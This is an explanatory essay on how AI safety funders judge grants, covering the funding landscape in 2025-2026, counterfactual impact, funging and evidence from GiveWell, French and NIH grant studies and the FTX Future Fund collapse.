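# Counterfactual impact, funging and leverage in AI safety grant decisions

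## The funders of AI safety research and how a grant is decided

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act against their operators' intentions. Outside the AI companies, small non-profits and university groups that depend on grants do much of this work, and a few foundations and wealthy donors supply most of the philanthropic money. These funders receive more good proposals than they fund, and they often receive the same ones. Each funder therefore has to estimate its grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what would happen if it made the grant and what would happen if it kept the money.

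Suppose a researcher wants $150,000 for a year's work on catching AI models that hide their reasoning. She sends one proposal to three funders: Coefficient Giving, the largest in the field; the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs grant rounds on behalf of rich donors; and the Transformative AI Fund, which makes small early grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000 according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. An evaluator at each funder correctly concludes that the project is good. If all three pay in full, she gets $450,000, three times what she needs, but if each assumes that another will pay, she gets nothing. The project is equally good in both cases, so a funder cannot decide whether to pay by judging its quality alone.

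### The marginal grant and the bar

In an invented example, a fund has $450,000 and five applicants who want $150,000 each. Its evaluator scores the expected value of their projects at 12, 9, 6, 5 and 2, and the fund pays for the top three. A marginal grant is one a funder would add if it had slightly more money, or drop if it had slightly less. With less money, this fund would drop the project that scores 6, and with another $150,000 it would add the one that scores 5. Its bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it makes a grant, is 6 points per $150,000. The fund is right to turn down the project that scores 5, even if it is excellent.

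Reviewers often endorse more projects than a round funds. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes a 2026 round in which the new platform grantmaking.ai received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the $1 million went to 33. After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of recommendations beyond what its donor was paying for, so that other donors could fund them.

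Each additional dollar given to a project usually achieves less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. Say the first $150,000 pays for the researcher's year and scores 9. A second $150,000 would let her hire an assistant and scores 4, and a third would mostly sit in reserve and scores 1. If SFF has already given the first $150,000, a grant of the same size from our fund would score 4, below its bar of 6. The evaluator should then reject the grant, even though the project is the same one they would have funded before SFF did.

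In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger called the organisation's approach "marginalist", meaning that an extra dollar should do about as much good in any of its funds, and money should move between them until it does. He added that many of its best grants had been "deeply inframarginal", or far above the funding bar, often because staff first had to recruit a founder. These successes are a poor guide to what a new donation would achieve, because they would have been funded without it and the new money would go to grants that only just meet the bar.

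A funder's bar for making a grant also changes with its budget and deadlines, so two funders who agree on every score can still disagree on whether to fund a proposal because one has more money. In AI safety, the scores given to proposals are judgements about research whose value may not be clear for years.

Funders are also short of staff time. Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire, that money would usually go out a year later. His piece is a recruitment post, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat, but Coefficient also named staff time as its main constraint in a later account of its expansion. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), large institutional funders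 rarely find it practical to evaluate small grants, so Coefficient may never give the researcher her $150,000, even if her project would easily clear its bar.

A restricted grant pays for a named project, while general support lets an organisation spend the money as it sees fit. The distinction hardly matters for a lone researcher with one project. A restriction can also have little effect on an organisation with a large budget. If the organisation had already set aside $150,000 of its own for the project, the grant frees that sum for the next item on its list, so the funder in effect pays for that item. The Survival and Flourishing Fund labels nearly all its recommendations "general support", which makes the recipient's discretion explicit. Its evaluators have to judge what an organisation would do with more money, and a good project in the application is only partial evidence of that.

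Answers also arrive at different times. Manifund says that the Transformative AI Fund aims to answer in six to eight weeks but may take longer, and that Coefficient's open call on capacity-building takes up to three months. SFF closed applications for its 2026 main round in April and published the results on September 30. But Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman only 12 days after the first conversation. So the first funder to answer the researcher has to guess what the others will do.

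### The funders in late 2026

The table gives Coefficient's own figures for its AI work. For the other funders, it gives rounded figures that Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, had collected by November 1, 2026. The table's last column matters more than the amounts.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Coefficient's forecast of its commitments |
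| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page that Longview has removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M | Ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no annual figure | about $100M | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from a finished round, several causes |
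| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | about $40M | Manifund's figure, from private communications |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Mostly the closing fund's remaining balance |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. These figures exclude biosecurity, to which it has committed more than $150 million so far this year.

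The "over $1 billion" that Coefficient directed in 2025 was for all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, and not just AI. For 2026 the total across causes is about $2 billion, Berger told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Roughly half of that goes to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to The Next Web (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile, because what remains after global health barely covers the AI commitments, let alone biosecurity and animals. The most likely explanation is that a commitment counts in full in the year Coefficient makes it. Its 2026 grants include more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three, and much of that money will reach researchers in 2027 or later.

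The public grants database doesn't settle the question either. Manifund used it to estimate $409 million for 2025, but that may be too high for AI alone because it includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic-risk opportunities in general. The database also omits some large AI grants, including Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

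SFF's figure is more reliable because the organisations and the amounts are public. SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million from its 2026 main round, compared with an advance estimate of $14 million to $28 million. But the total is a sum of recommendations. SFF has lowered it by about $1.4 million since the announcement, and some of the pledges depend on the recipient raising money elsewhere. The total also includes money for longevity research and work on animal communication. In 2025 about 86 percent of SFF's money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which assigned each recipient to one or two causes.

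Most of the other large figures are hoped-for amounts. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and also runs its own funds, reported more than $75 million for 2025 across all its causes, of which Manifund attributes about $60 million to AI safety. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* page documents a small part of this, reporting $11.1 million in payments to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, funds animal welfare as well as AI governance and AI welfare. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia. Its August 2026 job posting gives a figure of more than $60 million "mobilized" so far, which could mean raised, promised or paid. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, publishes no annual accounts.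 Manifund's own grants database estimates AISTOF's 2026 giving at $25 million, well below the $40 million in the table.

I would put least weight on the OpenAI Foundation's row, were this a bet; the report's figures give reason enough.

The Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. It had not published a list of these grants by November 1. It plans to spend at least $1 billion across all its programmes, and Manifund relays a report that this target counts approved agreements rather than money paid out.

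Several smaller funders matter more to someone who needs $150,000. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 1, almost all of them in 2026. Schmidt Sciences funds academic research, and the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years. Governments also run their own programmes.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

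From 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund would have been the obvious place for the researcher to apply first. It made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, many of them to individuals and new projects. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives several reasons for the closure: other funders had built large programmes for similar applicants, the managers had work they thought more valuable, and unusual grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund.

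About $2.8 million of the remaining balance goes to existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new shared grant round. About $0.9 million more seeds the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. The managers noted that without this split, they would have had to lower their funding bar significantly to spend the whole balance.

The number of grants fell sharply before the old fund closed. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025. As of November 1, the public database listed no grants from its successor, but it did not yet cover the months in which the first ones would have been made.

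### Why the totals do not add up

Some of these funders give to each other. In 2021 SFF recommended grants of $1,417,000 and $675,000 from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund, which then granted money to researchers. Adding the two funders' totals counts that $2.1 million twice. The same double counting occurs when Coefficient gives BlueDot $25.6 million in general support and BlueDot makes grants, or when AISTOF pays for projects through Manifund. AISTOF's $2.77 million there in 2026 equals about two-fifths of everything donated on the platform.

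Shared rounds also make it easy to count the same money twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page shows that SFF's total of $21.29 million for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million from a round organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. AI companies, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn fund the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a pool of more than $10 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, which announces commitments to the research group FAR.AI, lists that pool, Schmidt Sciences and SFF as separate supporters. A sound total counts money either when it leaves the original donor or when it reaches the people doing the work, but not both.

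Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture, which seems right for regranting. Its 2026 column totals about $1.85 billion, of which the rows for Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund make up $68 million, or under 4 percent. Overlap from advising donors is harder to identify. Coefficient advises more than 20 donors and introduces some of them to Longview and AISTOF, so two organisations could plausibly count the same gift as money they "directed" or "moved".

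### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient accounts for about 69 percent of the 2025 column, based on its own figure of $351 million rather than Manifund's higher estimate. This slightly overstates its share because the column has no figure for Astralis. In the 2026 column, its share falls to 54 percent if every funder gives as much as it plans to, or to 62 percent without the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. Many of the new donors hold their wealth in AI company shares, and The Next Web points out that a fall in those shares would also shrink safety budgets.

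The change since 2023 is harder to measure because Coefficient's series begins in 2024 and Manifund's table in 2025. There are certainly more funders. AISTOF, the OpenAI Foundation's AI programme and BlueDot's large-scale grantmaking have all appeared since 2023, when a reader of *EA Funds organisational update* hoped for a "less unipolar" field. But Coefficient has grown faster than the older independent funders. Its AI commitments were about four times SFF's total in 2024, ten times in 2025 and, on its forecast, nearly sixteen times in 2026.

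Even SFF now gets much of its money from Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a funder of the 2026 main round. Moskovitz supplies $29.03 million of the recommended funding and Tallinn supplies $34.10 million. Tallinn's part is about what he gave in 2025, so nearly all of SFF's growth is Moskovitz's money. Moskovitz also contributes to Lightcone Commons. The researcher can apply to more places than she could in 2023, but several of them get money from the same two donors.

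Coefficient Giving sees a danger in this. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) concedes that it had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI was raising the returns to technical safety research, and says it was good that AISTOF was already funding some of that work. Another funder helps in such a case only if different people decide how to spend its money, and some evaluators work for more than one funder. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis and now also evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons.

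## Counterfactual impact: what would happen without the grant

As a formula, counterfactual impact is a difference between two expected values:

impact = E[value if the funder makes the grant] − E[value if it does not]

Each E is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A research proposal mostly covers the first term, describing what the researcher will do and why it might work. The second term is harder to estimate because once a funder has paid, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had refused.

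GiveWell (2021), which researches global health charities and directs donors' money to them, defines the marginal impact of a donation as what it "actually causes to happen". Without a grant, most projects and the people who proposed them neither carry on as planned nor stop entirely. The grant therefore usually deserves part of the credit for a project, rather than all or none of it.

If our fund turns down the researcher who wants $150,000, another funder might pay her in full. She might get part of the money and do a smaller version of the project, or wait for the next grant round and start a year late. She might live on savings and do the work unpaid. Or she might drop the project and take a job, where her work would also have some value.

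### A worked example

Suppose the project has an expected value of 100 units if our fund pays for it. This invented figure already accounts for the chance that the research fails.

| What happens without the grant | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another funder pays in full | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| A half-value version goes ahead (smaller, later or unpaid) | 25% | 50 | 12.5 |
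| The researcher does other work | 45% | 20 | 9 |
| Expected value without the grant | | | 51.5 |

The grant adds 100 − 51.5 = 48.5 units, before counting any freed money. In the first row, our grant saves another funder $150,000, which it can spend on something else.

Crediting the grant with the whole project would overstate its impact by a factor of about two. Accounting for the other funder but not the other two rows would give 70 units, which is still more than 40 percent too high.

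The last row is easy to neglect because it doesn't involve funders. Suppose the researcher's alternative is a safety job at an AI company, where she would do work worth 80 units instead of 20. The expected value without the grant rises to 78.5, so the grant now adds only 21.5, even though the project and the other funders are the same. Researchers with strong records tend to have better alternatives, so the grant may make little difference for the applicant who looks safest on paper.

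Other funders are also more likely to want the best projects. Suppose a second proposal, from an unknown researcher with an unusual idea, is worth 80 units. The chance that another funder pays in full is only 5 percent. The chance of a half-value version, worth 40, is again 25 percent, and there is a 70 percent chance that the researcher does other work worth 20. The expected value without the grant is 28, so the grant adds 52 units, slightly more than a grant to the better project. An evaluator who applied the same discount to every applicant would get this ranking wrong.

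The half-value row covers several things, and the effect of delay may be the hardest to estimate. A method for testing a particular generation of AI models could lose most of its value if it arrives a year late, while a mathematical result might lose very little.

### Where the probabilities come from

Some of the most explicit published estimates come from global health. *The fungibility question*, a 2024 GiveWell blog post, discusses a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine during the rainy season. GiveWell's researchers estimate a 20 percent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders, the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative, would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell did not. In Togo they put the chance at 65 percent. They based these figures on conversations with government officials, other funders and experts. The difference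 is an important reason why GiveWell rates the programme at about 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto, but only about 11 times in Togo.

An AI safety funder can start by asking the applicant, on the application form, what other funding she has, where else she has applied and what she will do if the answer is no. Even the factual questions can be ambiguous. When Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost grants in 2022, it asked on its form for the amount "committed but not received". One applicant asked whether this meant money the old funder had promised or expenses the grantee had already taken on.

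The bigger problem is that applicants have a reason to understate their other options if a funder gives less to people who have them. A commenter on a 2024 post by Open Philanthropy thought that funders who cut their grants when other money arrives could push grantees to be dishonest about their funding. Answers about what an applicant will do if refused are even less reliable, because no funder can check them at the time and the applicant may not know.

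Calling the other funders solves part of this problem. They can confirm that an application exists and say roughly how it is doing. But their answer may depend on what the caller intends to do, in which case neither learns much.

The evaluator can check all these conversations against base rates, but she has to choose the right group. The 2026 grantmaking.ai round funded about 6 percent of its applicants, but 36 percent of the projects that its reviewers endorsed, if every funded project was one of those. An evaluator who already thinks highly of a project should start closer to 36 percent, because other reviewers will probably like it too. In the worked example, if the last row absorbs the difference, replacing the 30 percent with 6 percent raises the grant's impact to about 68 units, and replacing it with 36 percent lowers it to about 44. The evaluator needs the chance that any of several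 funders would pay, which neither rate quite measures.

Base rates in AI safety also go out of date quickly. Coefficient has grown so fast since 2024 that what happened to a project rejected in 2023 is weak evidence of what would happen to one rejected today.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Angelo Tomedi, a reader of GiveWell's 2024 post, asked in the comments where the 20 and 65 percent figures came from, and why they weren't 1, 5 or 80 percent. Tomedi also asked whether there was evidence for the numbers or GiveWell was pulling them "out of a hat", and why it didn't give ranges.

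Chandler Brotak replied for GiveWell that the estimates were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell had occasionally checked how often someone else funded programmes it had declined, and hoped to do this more. It gave a single figure because it relied partly on a bottom-line estimate to decide on grants. Elsewhere it published ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile to show its uncertainty. GiveWell had already written in 2018 that these adjustments involve more guesswork than most of its cost-effectiveness analysis. At the time it put the chance that nobody else would fund a marginal programme at about 70 percent for the malaria medicine and 40 percent for bednets.

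The reply is right, within limits. A funder who refuses to estimate the chance that someone else will pay still has to make or reject the grant, and if it credits the grant with the whole project, it has in effect assumed that this chance is zero. A rough estimate is also often enough. Suppose the fund in the worked example has a bar of 40 units for a grant of this size. With the other assumptions unchanged, the grant clears the bar as long as the chance of another funder paying is below about 41 percent. An evaluator who can't tell whether the chance is 15 or 25 percent can still decide, provided she is fairly confident that it is not 50 percent.

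Tomedi's objection has more force against errors that run in one direction. Evaluators spend weeks on a project they have come to like, and may underrate the chance that it would have managed without their grant. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025) gives an example. GiveWell had assumed that 5 to 10 percent of young children would have access to a bednet without its campaigns. After analysing survey data and talking to experts, it estimated that 25 to 30 percent would use nets from other sources, so the original figure was too low by a factor of about three or more. The change cut the campaigns' estimated cost-effectiveness by 20 to 25 percent but did not alter any grant decision. The error was about what households would do rather than what funders would do, but both are guesses about what would happen without the grant.

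GiveWell has also underestimated a programme's impact. It had assumed that the number of unvaccinated children would fall by 5 percent a year without its vaccination programme, but surveys suggested 2 percent. Using the lower figure made the programme look 8 to 20 percent better. In both cases GiveWell could correct its estimate because somebody had surveyed households, but there is no equivalent survey of what funders would have done.

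As one follow-up to its 2023 review, GiveWell planned to look back at "close calls", meaning campaigns it had strongly considered but not funded. By December 2025 it had not reported doing this. It had commissioned a $197,000 external review of how its money affects other funders, but had postponed most other work on that question while it dealt with cuts in US aid.

Those cuts also led GiveWell to try relying less on the estimate. Some of its recent grants require the recipient to return unspent money if US government funding resumes before the campaign begins. An AI safety funder could similarly promise to pay only if no other funder has done so by a given date. The funder would not need as accurate a forecast, but the researcher would face uncertainty until that date.

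### Bednet distributions that lost a funder

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) buys bednets for mass distributions. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) examines whether those nets would have arrived anyway. It is unusual in following named projects after a particular funder had dropped out. GiveWell searched its own old reviews and archived versions of AMF's list of future distributions for cases that AMF had considered but not funded. It then asked AMF and two outside malaria experts what had happened in each place, and checked Global Fund grant reports where it could.

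| Distribution | Nets under discussion | Delay | Who paid in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 2013 | Over 3 million | 6 to 9 months | Global Fund and several others |
| Senegal, 2013 | About 600,000 | About 6 months | President's Malaria Initiative |
| Togo, 2012 | 500,000 | At least 18 months | Red Cross and UN Foundation |
| Nigeria, 2013 | 0.5 to 1.8 million | A couple of months | A major funder, identity uncertain |
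| Cameroon, 2013 | 2 to 12 million | About 3 years | Global Fund and the government (planned) |

Another funder paid, or had committed to pay, in all five cases. Asking only whether the projects went ahead without AMF would miss the harm done by the delays. The distribution in Sierra Leone took place during an Ebola outbreak. In Togo, the areas with less malaria went without nets while the worst-affected areas received them. Malaria cases rose in Cameroon in 2015, and one of the experts thought that old nets wearing out was the likely cause.

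The delays average about 14 months. If distributions normally happen every three years, a delay that long leaves families sleeping under worn-out nets or none for more than a third of a cycle. These projects therefore belong in the second row of the worked example's table rather than the first.

Five cases are too few to estimate a probability, however, and Cameroon, the most doubtful of them, accounts for half of the total delay. A Global Fund report recorded about eight million nets distributed there in late 2011, so the next round may not have been due until 2014. GiveWell also said it had not fully investigated whether a lack of money was the main cause of each delay. Much of its information came from AMF, which had an interest in the answer, although the outside experts confirmed several of the accounts.

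The look-back also found that no single large funder was ready to fill the gaps. The replacement money came from many places, including savings on the price of nets and funds moved from other malaria programmes. AI safety has far fewer possible sources of replacement money. Coefficient supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money, so the chance that another funder would pay depends heavily on that one organisation's decisions.

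### What happens to rejected research projects

Medical research offers larger samples. Decullier, Huot and Chapuis (2014), in *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme*, followed up 481 clinical research projects that French hospitals had submitted to a national scheme in 2000, and obtained answers about 366 of them eight to ten years after the applications. Ninety percent of the projects that the scheme funded had started, as had 40 percent of those it rejected.

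Their results make it possible to divide the rejected projects further. The investigators reported whether 271 of them had started:

- 62 projects, or 23 percent, started with money from elsewhere or from the same scheme in another year.
- 46 projects, or 17 percent, started with no declared funding at all.
- 163 projects, or 60 percent, never started.

These are close to the three rows of the worked example. If we replace the invented frequencies with the French ones and keep the same values, the grant adds about 56 units instead of 48.5. That probably overstates the grant's impact, because the scheme presumably chose the better projects, which would have found other money more often than the rejected ones did.

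Decullier and her co-authors conclude that the scheme "did not increase the publication rate", but that rate covers only projects that started. Among those, 63 percent of the funded projects and 61 percent of the rejected ones led to a publication. Among all projects that applied, the figures were about 55 and 24 percent, because more of the rejected projects never started. Some of that gap reflects the quality of the projects, but a funder who looked only at those that started would miss the main effect of its money, which was to help projects start.

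In an earlier study, projects that started without funding were about two-thirds as likely to finish as those that started with it. *Impact of funding on biomedical research* (Decullier and Chapuis, 2006) traced 114 of the 142 projects that applicants submitted to a regional committee in Lyon in 1997. Of the 48 with no declared funding, 30 started and 12 of those finished, or 40 percent, compared with 62 percent of the funded projects that started. The national study found a smaller gap, 54 against 69 percent, which could be due to chance.

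The applicants in both studies worked in or around French hospitals, and the researchers suspected that hospital budgets had paid for some of the "unfunded" work. Similarly, a professor who wants to add an AI safety project to her existing research already has a salary, and possibly some students and spare computing time. An independent researcher applying for her own living costs has none of these, so the French figures probably overstate how often she would go ahead without a grant.

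### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Rejected applicants differ from successful ones in more than luck, so simply comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of a grant. One way around this is to compare people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one. Reviewers score the applications, and the agency funds them roughly in order of score until the money runs out, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff have nearly the same scores. This comparison is well suited to decisions about marginal grants, because those are also near the cutoff.

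Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used the funding cutoff at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to estimate the effect of receiving a grant. Their data covered all applications, successful and unsuccessful, for the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. They estimated that a grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication.

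This result has at least two possible explanations, and it may be less damaging to the NIH than it sounds. The unsuccessful applicants may have found other money and carried on, in which case the grants mostly displaced other funding. Or they may have had less money and published about as much, because the number of papers a scientist writes doesn't depend much on the size of the budget.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* supports the second explanation, at least for young researchers in the United Kingdom. It compared successful and unsuccessful applicants after weighting them to make the two groups similar. The winners had considerably higher research income afterwards, but the groups did not differ significantly in publications or citations. This is weaker evidence than a comparison at a funding line, because weighting can correct only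 for characteristics that appear in the data. Still, if the winners really had much more money and no more papers, counting papers is a poor way to measure what the extra money achieved.

Grants for young scientists in Russia had similar results. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that articles, citations and doctoral defences increased no more among winners than among rejected applicants. The paper found a small effect when it combined these results with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark, but attributed it to the winners having been more productive from the start.

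Rejection seems to change people's careers. Williams's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* reports on a comparison of early-career applicants just above and below a funding line. Those just below it won half as much grant money over the next eight years, partly because they applied for less. This matters when estimating what other funders will do, because a refusal can lead some applicants to stop asking, which lowers the chance that another funder pays.

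Others leave altogether. According to Physics World, a study of early-career applicants to the NIH found that those who narrowly missed funding were 13 percent more likely to disappear from its system over the following ten years. The study also found that the setback improved outcomes for some of those who stayed. This should not reassure funders much. If the weaker applicants were the ones who left, rejection could seem beneficial when only those who stayed are counted. Funders would also have to weigh any real improvement against the lost work of those who quit.

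These studies measure a scientist's total output on any subject, which is not quite what an AI safety funder needs to know. Suppose that our researcher fails to get her $150,000, moves to a project on making chatbots faster and publishes two papers, the same number she would have published with the grant. By the studies' measure, the grant would have had no effect, but the funder would consider the effect large because without the grant nobody studied how AI models hide their reasoning. The French studies are more useful because they examine what became of the project.

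The evidence could be much better if funding agencies shared their records. According to the Good Science Project, when the US National Academies were asked to evaluate two NIH grant programmes, they requested the reviewers' scores for the applications, but the NIH refused, citing confidentiality. In 2023 the Academies also criticised the National Science Foundation for withholding data on applicants.

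### The FTX collapse

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is the one event in AI safety that looks like an experiment. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, set up the fund in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety and biosecurity. In its first public update, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund's staff announced that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

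For estimating counterfactuals, this has a great advantage over studying rejected applicants, because the projects lost their money when the funder failed, not because a reviewer thought them weak. In principle, one could go through the list of grants and find out which projects other funders rescued, which shrank and which ended.

Nobody seems to have published such a count. The available evidence is a handful of cases and some announcements. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees in its focus areas who had not received money they were promised, or had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It also offered to forward applications to other large donors.

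Some projects found a new funder after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy gave $350,000 over three years to Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, which studies how neural networks generalise to new data. One commenter on Open Philanthropy's 2024 post described losing an FTX grant for a fixed period of research. Another funder covered part of his salary and Open Philanthropy paid the rest, partly after he had done the work. The collapse apparently did not change how long he worked.

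Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 on career transitions for individual grantees, which suggests that at least some of them would not continue the work FTX had been funding. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported that some grantees had no funding, while others had money they feared they would have to give back. The collapse also affected recipients outside AI. Fortune (2022) described recipients searching for replacement money within days, including the news organisation ProPublica, which had a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation.

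Every row of the worked example has at least a plausible real case behind it, but these cases can't tell us how probable each outcome is. Projects that found a new funder are likely to appear in a grants database, and their leaders are still around to comment on forum posts, while projects that quietly ended leave much less evidence. Counting the visible cases would therefore overstate how often projects found replacement funding.

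The end of 2022 was also an unusual time to lose a grant. Open Philanthropy had paused most of its longtermist funding, the category that included AI safety, although it still considered urgent requests, and its available assets had fallen by half. This made it harder than usual to find another funder, while the special call for FTX grantees made it easier, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. The fear of having to repay money also disrupted projects in a way that an ordinary refusal would not.

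Following up with applicants the Long-Term Future Fund rejected would avoid several of these problems. They applied over many years, and the evaluators' scores would show who had narrowly missed funding. The method can be simple. The French researchers used questionnaires or interviews up to a decade after the applications and still got answers about three-quarters of the projects. An AI safety funder would need to ask whether the project went ahead, when, who paid for it, and what the applicant did instead.

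The small size of the field would limit the precision of a survey. If fifty applicants who had narrowly missed a grant replied, the margin of error on the share who found another funder would be up to 14 percentage points either way. That would be enough to distinguish a 20 percent chance from a 65 percent one, as GiveWell tries to do for Sokoto and Togo. It would not reliably distinguish 35 percent from 45, the range in which the decision in the worked example changes.

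## Funging: when a grant frees another funder's money

Grantmakers use "funging", from "fungibility", to mean that a grant replaces money another funder would have given to the same project, which that funder can then use elsewhere. In the first row of the worked example, another funder would have paid the researcher in full, so our fund's grant doesn't change her project and only frees that funder's $150,000.

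Let p be the probability that another funder would have paid. Let r be the value of that funder's next-best use of the money, as a fraction of the project's value. With probability 1 − p nobody else would have paid, and the grant achieves everything it appears to. With probability p it achieves only r times as much, because its real effect is to pay for the other funder's next choice. On average, the grant keeps this fraction of its apparent value:

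fraction kept = (1 − p) + p·r

The same expression equals 1 − p(1 − r), so the grant loses p(1 − r) of its apparent value. The loss is large only if the other funder was likely to pay and would spend the freed money on something much worse. If p is 50 percent and r is 0.2, the grant keeps 60 percent of its apparent value. This simple version assumes the project is worth nothing unless somebody pays for it in full.

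### GiveWell's malaria figures

GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) calculates this effect for Burkina Faso, using a "unit of value" equal to doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell estimates that $1 million spent on preventive malaria medicine there produces about 105,000 units. It puts the chance that the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative would otherwise have paid at 50 percent, and it thinks their other activities would produce about 15,000 units for the same money, or a seventh as much. If one of them would have paid, the grant achieves 90,000 units less than it seems to. At a 50 percent chance, the expected reduction is 45,000 units, or 43 percent, which lowers the programme's cost-effectiveness from about 31 times that of cash transfers to 18 times. The formula gives the same result, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/7 is about 0.57, the share of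 the value that remains.

For Sokoto State and Togo, GiveWell used the two values of p given earlier and estimated that the Global Fund's alternatives were about 14 percent as valuable as the malaria programme.

| | Sokoto State | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another funder would pay (p) | 20% | 65% |
| Fraction kept if r is 14% | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Reported cost-effectiveness, in multiples of cash | about 30 | about 11 |
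| Implied cost-effectiveness before funging | about 36 | about 25 |

Funging alone would make the programme 1.9 times as cost-effective in Sokoto as in Togo, but the reported figures differ by a factor of 2.7. The programme would therefore look about 1.4 times as cost-effective in Sokoto even if no other funder existed. This remaining difference must come from other inputs, such as child deaths from malaria and the cost of reaching each child, both of which vary by location in GiveWell's model.

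The 14 percent is Burkina Faso's ratio and probably doesn't fit Togo. GiveWell estimates that Global Fund money is worth about 4.5 times cash, which is a seventh of Burkina Faso's figure of 31 but closer to a fifth of Togo's. Togo's higher r would explain why the largest funging cut GiveWell reports for any location is 51 percent, rather than the 56 percent that a p of 65 percent and an r of 14 percent would give. Because r is higher when the same alternative is compared with a weaker project, an evaluator can't estimate it once for each funder and reuse it.

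The value of freed money also depends on which funder it returns to. GiveWell valued money freed from Gavi, which funds vaccines, about twice as highly as cash transfers, less than half its figure for the Global Fund. It was replying to a reader, Ben Millwood, who had suggested that treating freed money as worthless might be an acceptable simplification for programmes far better than the alternatives. But he doubted that this would hold for a specialised malaria funder, whose next project might be nearly as good as the one it lost. Most AI safety funders are specialised in this way.

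GiveWell's 2018 guesses about which programmes would go unfunded imply a p of 30 percent for the malaria medicine and 60 percent for bednets. With an r of 14 percent, the medicine would keep 0.74 of its value and the nets 0.48. GiveWell's published adjustments at the time were much milder, at 0.98 and 0.8. They also count leverage, meaning money that the charities drew in from others, but governments paid only a small share of either programme's costs. GiveWell must therefore have valued what the displaced funders would do instead much more highly than an r of 14 percent implies. For bednets, an r of about two-thirds would produce the published figure.

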